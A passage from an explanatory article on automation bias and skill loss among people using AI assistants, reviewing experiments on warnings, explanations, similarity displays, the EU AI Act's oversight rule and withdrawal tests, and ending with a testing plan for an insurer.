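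The experiment had 30 people in each group, too few to show that the written reply did harm. But the experiment shows that a warning can work, although warnings about biased writing assistants failed. The timing may explain the difference, since this warning appeared beside the message it concerned. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also reports that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias.

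Repetition could weaken any of these steps. Doctors who see too many alerts start dismissing them, and *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing functions can even increase automation bias. If staff must fill in a "reason" box, after a week they may paste in "agree with AI assessment" each time, leaving the company with a record of reasoning they didn't do.

Tim Miller, who proposed giving people evidence without a recommendation, raises a more basic objection to forcing functions in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He accepts that they can make people consider other options, but points out that existing ones still explain only the machine's choice. For example, a doctor who has to wait 30 seconds to see the case for surgery still hasn't seen the case for physiotherapy. Asking the doctor for an alternative would be more useful if the assistant then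 supplied evidence about it.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

In many experiments, people failed to spot an AI's bad reasoning even when they were shown an explanation of how it reached its answer. Some seem to have treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. Explanations were supposed to make forcing functions unnecessary by helping people catch bad reasoning.

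*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that most of the explanations in earlier experiments were too much work to use. One experiment asked people to judge a meal's nutritional content from a photo, and the explanation listed values for the separate ingredients. Checking the list took about as much effort as judging the meal, so people had little reason to do it. On this account, people choose between doing the task, checking the AI and simply accepting its answer by weighing the effort each takes against what they stand to gain.

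They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI:

- In easy mazes, people over-relied just as much with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance.
- Two studies varied how hard the explanation was to follow. The easier it was, the more it reduced over-reliance.
- When a right answer earned more money, people accepted fewer wrong ones.
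- In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

The argument can be written as a comparison. The benefit of checking one answer is:

expected loss avoided = chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × cost of the error

Checking is worthwhile if this is more than the check itself costs.

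Suppose an AI reads suppliers' invoices and fills in the amount to pay. It gets 4% of them wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $50 to fix. A clerk who checks an invoice catches 90% of the errors, so checking avoids an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.90 × $50 = $1.80 per invoice. The clerk's time costs 40 cents a minute.

| How the clerk checks | Time | Cost of checking | Net benefit per invoice |
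|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole invoice | 6 minutes | $2.40 | −$0.60 |
| Reads a long explanation of the AI's answer | 5 minutes | $2.00 | −$0.20 |
| Looks at the line the AI took the figure from | 1 minute | $0.40 | +$1.40 |

Accepting the AI's figure unchecked is sensible in the first two cases, even though it lets through every error. It is no longer sensible when a line is highlighted, because checking then takes little effort.

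A cheap check may also catch fewer errors. If some suppliers put a discount on another page, a clerk who looks only at the highlighted line will miss it. But even if the check caught only 60% of the errors, it would prevent $1.20 in losses for 40 cents of work.

If the AI improves and gets only 0.5% of invoices wrong, the one-minute check costs 40 cents but avoids an average loss of only about 23 cents. The company should then check a sample, or only invoices for which an error would cost more than about $89. A forcing function that made the clerk examine every invoice would waste money, and the clerk would probably learn to click through without looking.

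The person checking may weigh these sums differently from the company. Because the company bears the loss from an error, a clerk with 200 invoices to finish by five o'clock may skip a check that is clearly worthwhile. Paying for accuracy can bring the clerk's interests closer to the company's, but people paid this way still made many errors in the film quiz and the reasoning puzzles. Setting aside time for checking would address the cause more directly.

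People also need a fair idea of how often the AI fails. Someone who believes it is right 99% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time, will decide that most checks aren't worth the effort, which would be reasonable if their estimate were correct.

A clear limit of the maze studies is that a maze has a definite answer people can verify for themselves. People can't check a prediction about whether a student will pass in the same way, and an explanation that lists the AI's reasons doesn't make the prediction much easier to verify. The studies show that over-reliance changes with effort and reward, but they don't show that people consciously weigh the two, or that anchoring plays no part.

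Another approach is to give people part of an explanation and have them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and one with 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one. This is what we would expect if people catch more errors when answers are easier to check, since withholding part of the explanation makes people think harder but also makes the answer harder to check.

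A writing assistant's equivalent of the highlighted line is a link from each claim to the sentence meant to support it. The salon manager whose AI rewrite says the booking system "cut" complaints could follow the link, find only two monthly totals, and see that they don't establish the cause. The link wouldn't show that bookings had also fallen, because the text doesn't mention it.

### Showing writers how much AI text they have used

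In writing, the problem is often a gradual drift towards the AI's words and ideas rather than a wrong answer the writer could catch. Welzel and Vincent built their editor to show this drift. It updates its similarity scores as the writer types, so they can see their text becoming more like the AI's suggestion and decide whether they mind.

Four undergraduates tried the score display, each writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice while thinking aloud. The scores appeared to make the students more aware of how they were using the AI's text. With only four participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that the display changed what anyone wrote. Thinking aloud could also have made the students more reflective than usual.

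A writer can lower a word-overlap score without thinking any harder, by replacing "loyalty" with "faithfulness" and keeping the AI's argument whole. Someone who independently reached the same conclusion as the AI could just as easily see a high score and change a sentence they believed. If the writer of the budget email kept "it looks great" and typed everything else themselves, the score could be low even though those three words misstate their opinion.

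A warning may protect people without making them more aware of manipulation. In the experiment with the cartoon dog, the warning that changed people's choices didn't make them significantly more likely to identify manipulation or to report noticing it. Researchers testing the similarity display should therefore compare people's finished texts with opinions they recorded beforehand, as well as ask whether they found the scores useful.

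### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...". The Act calls this tendency automation bias and notes it particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output.

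The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 delayed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

The experiments give little reason to think that awareness will be enough to prevent over-reliance. People warned about a biased writing assistant still shifted their opinions, and doctors with 20 hours of AI training did worse when some of the AI's recommendations were flawed. Forcing functions demand more of people than a warning does, but people using them in the meal experiment still accepted 48% of the AI's wrong ingredients. An overseer can understand automation bias and still have no practical way to tell which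 outputs are wrong.

The Act sets no target for the share of errors an overseer should catch. A company that relies on human review to make a system safe should measure that share itself, by planting realistic errors among ordinary cases and counting both the errors its reviewers catch and the correct outputs they reject. It should run the test at normal working speed. If a proper check of a loan application takes ten minutes and reviewers have only two, most reviewers will have to accept the AI's answer, even if they know the risk.

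## Checking how people perform once the AI is gone

When an assistant is accurate, people who copy its answers score as well as people who work out their own and use the AI only to check, so good results can't show whether people are still thinking. The manager in the outage example could give excellent repair estimates for a year by repeating the AI's, and nobody would know until a failure took down the assistant too. Similarly, Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that competitive programmers who use AI to avoid practising can produce code as good as that of programmers who use it to practise better.

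Results with the AI can even be misleading about how people will perform without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had 111 people finish a game of Othello, in which players capture each other's discs, with advice from a chatbot that had access to the best move. People who asked it what to play more often tended to end that game with more discs (a correlation of 0.38) but do worse in two later games without it (−0.22).

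### The withdrawal test

The remedy is to take the AI away. A full withdrawal test measures people without AI, gives them a period with it, and then sets them new tasks of the same kind without it. A control group, chosen at random, does everything without AI. The result is the difference between two changes:

effect on unaided performance = AI group's change − control group's change

Without a control group, researchers can't separate the AI's effect from practice or tiredness. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested 124 people on puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. In the middle phase, some people could pay a little of their earnings for an AI to reveal where one object went. Between the first phase and the last, those with the cheapest help improved by 1.32 correct placements per minute, compared with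 1.95 for the control group. That is about a third less improvement, though the difference could be due to chance. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but people who had been offered the cheapest help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 in the control group.

### A few minutes of help with fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. GPT-5 had already been given each problem and its solution, so they could just type "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same final three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend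 on getting answers right.

The second experiment repeated this with 667 people. In the third, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They had AI help on five questions and none on the last three. Each session took about 15 minutes, so people had the AI for roughly ten.

| Final three problems, without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
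|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weaker solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six.

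Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant:

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and people who asked for answers did much worse. But people chose how to use the AI, so part of the gap between these two groups could come from differences that already existed. In the third row, people who ignored the AI worked under almost the same conditions as the control group, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. They must have been more able or more determined to begin with, although this didn't show in their results on the three easy problems beforehand.

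### Missed practice, low motivation or lost ability

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do. Their results also have simpler explanations.

One explanation is missed practice. The control group worked through every fraction problem, while many people in the AI group copied the answers. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems had also appeared earlier in the session, which favoured anyone who had worked it out. On this account, the AI group missed a chance to improve but didn't lose any ability.

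Lower motivation could also explain some of the gap. People who have just lost a convenient tool, and who will earn the same whatever they answer, may see little reason to try. Extra skipping could account for at most about half of the gap in each experiment. In the second, for example, the AI group's solve rate was six points lower and its skip rate three points higher. Wrong answers made up the rest, but carelessness could have caused some of those too. Wu and colleagues paid for correct answers in their final phase and found no difference in accuracy, though their AI revealed only one position at a time and people used it sparingly.

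Two additions to the design would help separate these explanations. Paying for right answers in the final phase would show how much of the loss comes from lower motivation. A third group could spend the middle phase on something unrelated. If that group did as badly afterwards as the AI group, the AI would have replaced practice without damaging any skill. An employer could then deal with the problem by scheduling unaided practice.

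Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show how long the loss lasts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a longer trial by Barcaui with 120 students. On a surprise test after 45 days, those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

### Four weeks of judging news

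Rani and colleagues studied how 67 people judged real and fake news in sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged four headline-image pairs alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new pairs alone.

Talking to the AI raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. When people judged new pairs alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They got worse at spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

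The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, because they came after a two-week break from the chatbot. These judgements were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, which could be due to chance. So the clearest decline was in performance just after using the AI, and Rani and colleagues think tiredness may have contributed to it.

The study also had no control group, as the researchers acknowledge. People might have become bored by the third session, or the later pairs might have been harder. The results give good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to spot fakes, but they can't show that the AI made anyone worse at it. An earlier study by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, found neither a gain nor a loss. Its 80 participants went from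 about 60% accuracy to 90% with the AI, then back to 60% on new items without it.

The four-week study offers only weak evidence that questions work better than direct answers. The researchers used a language model to label what the chatbot did in each conversation. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fake items during the conversation (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy when people worked alone afterwards (r = 0.29). But the researchers didn't assign people to a chatbot that asked questions, and they compared about 20 strategies, so some correlations of that size will appear by chance.

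Guiding questions were correlated even more strongly with how well people did before the conversations (r = 0.46). Perhaps the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task, since it had less to correct. Asking people how confident they were, which is also a kind of question, was correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (r = −0.42).

### What workers say about their own effort

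*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. For example, one teacher noticed that an AI picture for a lesson on handwashing had no soap dispensers, and changed her prompt.

For each task, respondents rated how AI had changed the effort needed for six kinds of thinking, such as analysing a problem or evaluating an answer, and overall they reported less effort. People who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report thinking critically, and people who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to.

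The survey can show where people feel they can put in less effort, but not whether anyone's thinking got worse. Respondents compared their effort with what they thought the task would have taken without AI, and nobody tested their work or their unaided skill. They may have put in less effort because they accepted the AI's output carelessly or because the AI did the tedious part. The link with confidence could also run in either direction, because people who rarely check an AI will find few of its mistakes and may come to trust it more.

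### When people learn from AI help

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that access to AI can improve later unaided work. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those sessions used it. Supervisors watched for cheating.

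Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information.

This is consistent with the results on fractions. Most people in Liu and colleagues' experiments already knew how to add fractions and mainly needed practice, which the AI let them skip. The students were learning something new, and they used the AI mostly to explain it. They also knew they would be tested and that their pay depended on their results, which gave them a reason to learn from the AI as well as copy from it. Students who had the AI write for them lost their advantage in essay quality once they had to write alone, but this group probably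 had fewer than ten students.

Other experiments have found little effect, or effects that depend on experience. Li and colleagues' Othello players did about as well alone after using the chatbot as a group of 100 who had never had it, although the chatbot users rated themselves as more successful. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones.

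### Whether hints and questions preserve skill

The best evidence for hints comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 secondary-school students, which Fan summarises. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised students' scores on maths practice by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. Because the researchers assigned the tutors at random, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the comparison of people who chose to ask for hints. It suggests that hints can prevent most of the harm, but it doesn't suggest that they teach people more than practising alone.

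Two of the other studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, people who worked for longer before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made little difference. The Othello players who most often explained their thinking to the chatbot did better afterwards than people who had never had AI. In both studies, people may have chosen to work this way because they were already more thoughtful, which could explain their better results.

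Questions alone may not be enough. They had no significant effect on later problems in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, and Maier and colleagues didn't test whether people kept elaborating their ideas without the questions. Fan also describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students. The odds of revising were about three times as high when students got feedback on what to change as when they got prompts to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best.

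### Which skills to keep

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Suppose an AI assistant saves an employee half an hour a day, or 110 hours over 220 working days. If it fails on two days a year and the employee needs an extra hour on each of those days because they are out of practice, the loss is two hours. Keeping up the skill just for those two days would be a poor use of time.

Performance without AI matters more when people need the skill to check the AI's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, those who used AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. They finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding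 errors in code, which developers have to do when an AI writes the program. Beginners also need some skills to learn others. An accountant can leave fractions to a machine, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra.

### A plan for an organisation

An insurer that wants to know whether an assistant weakens its claims staff's judgement could run this test over about four months:

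1. *Choose the skill.* Pick something staff must do when the assistant is down, or need in order to catch its mistakes, such as spotting a suspicious claim.
2. *Test everyone without AI.* Use 20 closed claims whose outcomes the company knows, and record accuracy and time.
3. *Assign access at random.* One group gets an assistant that recommends a decision, another gets one that asks questions first, and a third waits until the test is over. The waiting group is the control. If colleagues are likely to share the assistant, assign whole teams.
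4. *Let people work normally for three months.* Record how often they ask for answers, hints or explanations.
5. *Test everyone again without AI.* Use new claims of similar difficulty, and include a few of an unfamiliar kind. Offer a small bonus for accuracy, and count skipped claims separately from wrong answers.
6. *Repeat the test a month later.* Staff should work without the assistant during that month, and the control group should keep waiting, so that the test shows whether any difference lasts.
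7. *Test the assistant's benefits too.* Have both AI groups judge some claims with it, including some that it gets wrong, so that the company can weigh any loss of skill against better or faster work.

Someone should supervise the unaided tests. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT appeared, students began to answer maths word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, faster relative to problems with graphs. This happened on unsupervised assessments but not on supervised ones.

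Staff may also hide their difficulties if they think the results will affect their pay or promotion. Fan recommends asking for consent, keeping the data away from anyone who grades or disciplines the participants, and never using it for important decisions about individuals.

The company also needs enough people. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

people per group ≈ 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

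Liu and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations in their second experiment. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 400 people per group. If scores on the first test correlate at 0.7 with scores on the last, adjusting for them reduces the number needed to about 200 per group. Assigning whole teams to each group, rather than individuals, raises the number again.

Even with that adjustment, an insurer with 60 claims staff, 20 in each group, could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. It might find a severe loss of skill, but "no significant difference" wouldn't show that the assistant was harmless. To detect smaller differences, it could pool its results with those of other insurers or repeat the test with each new intake of staff.
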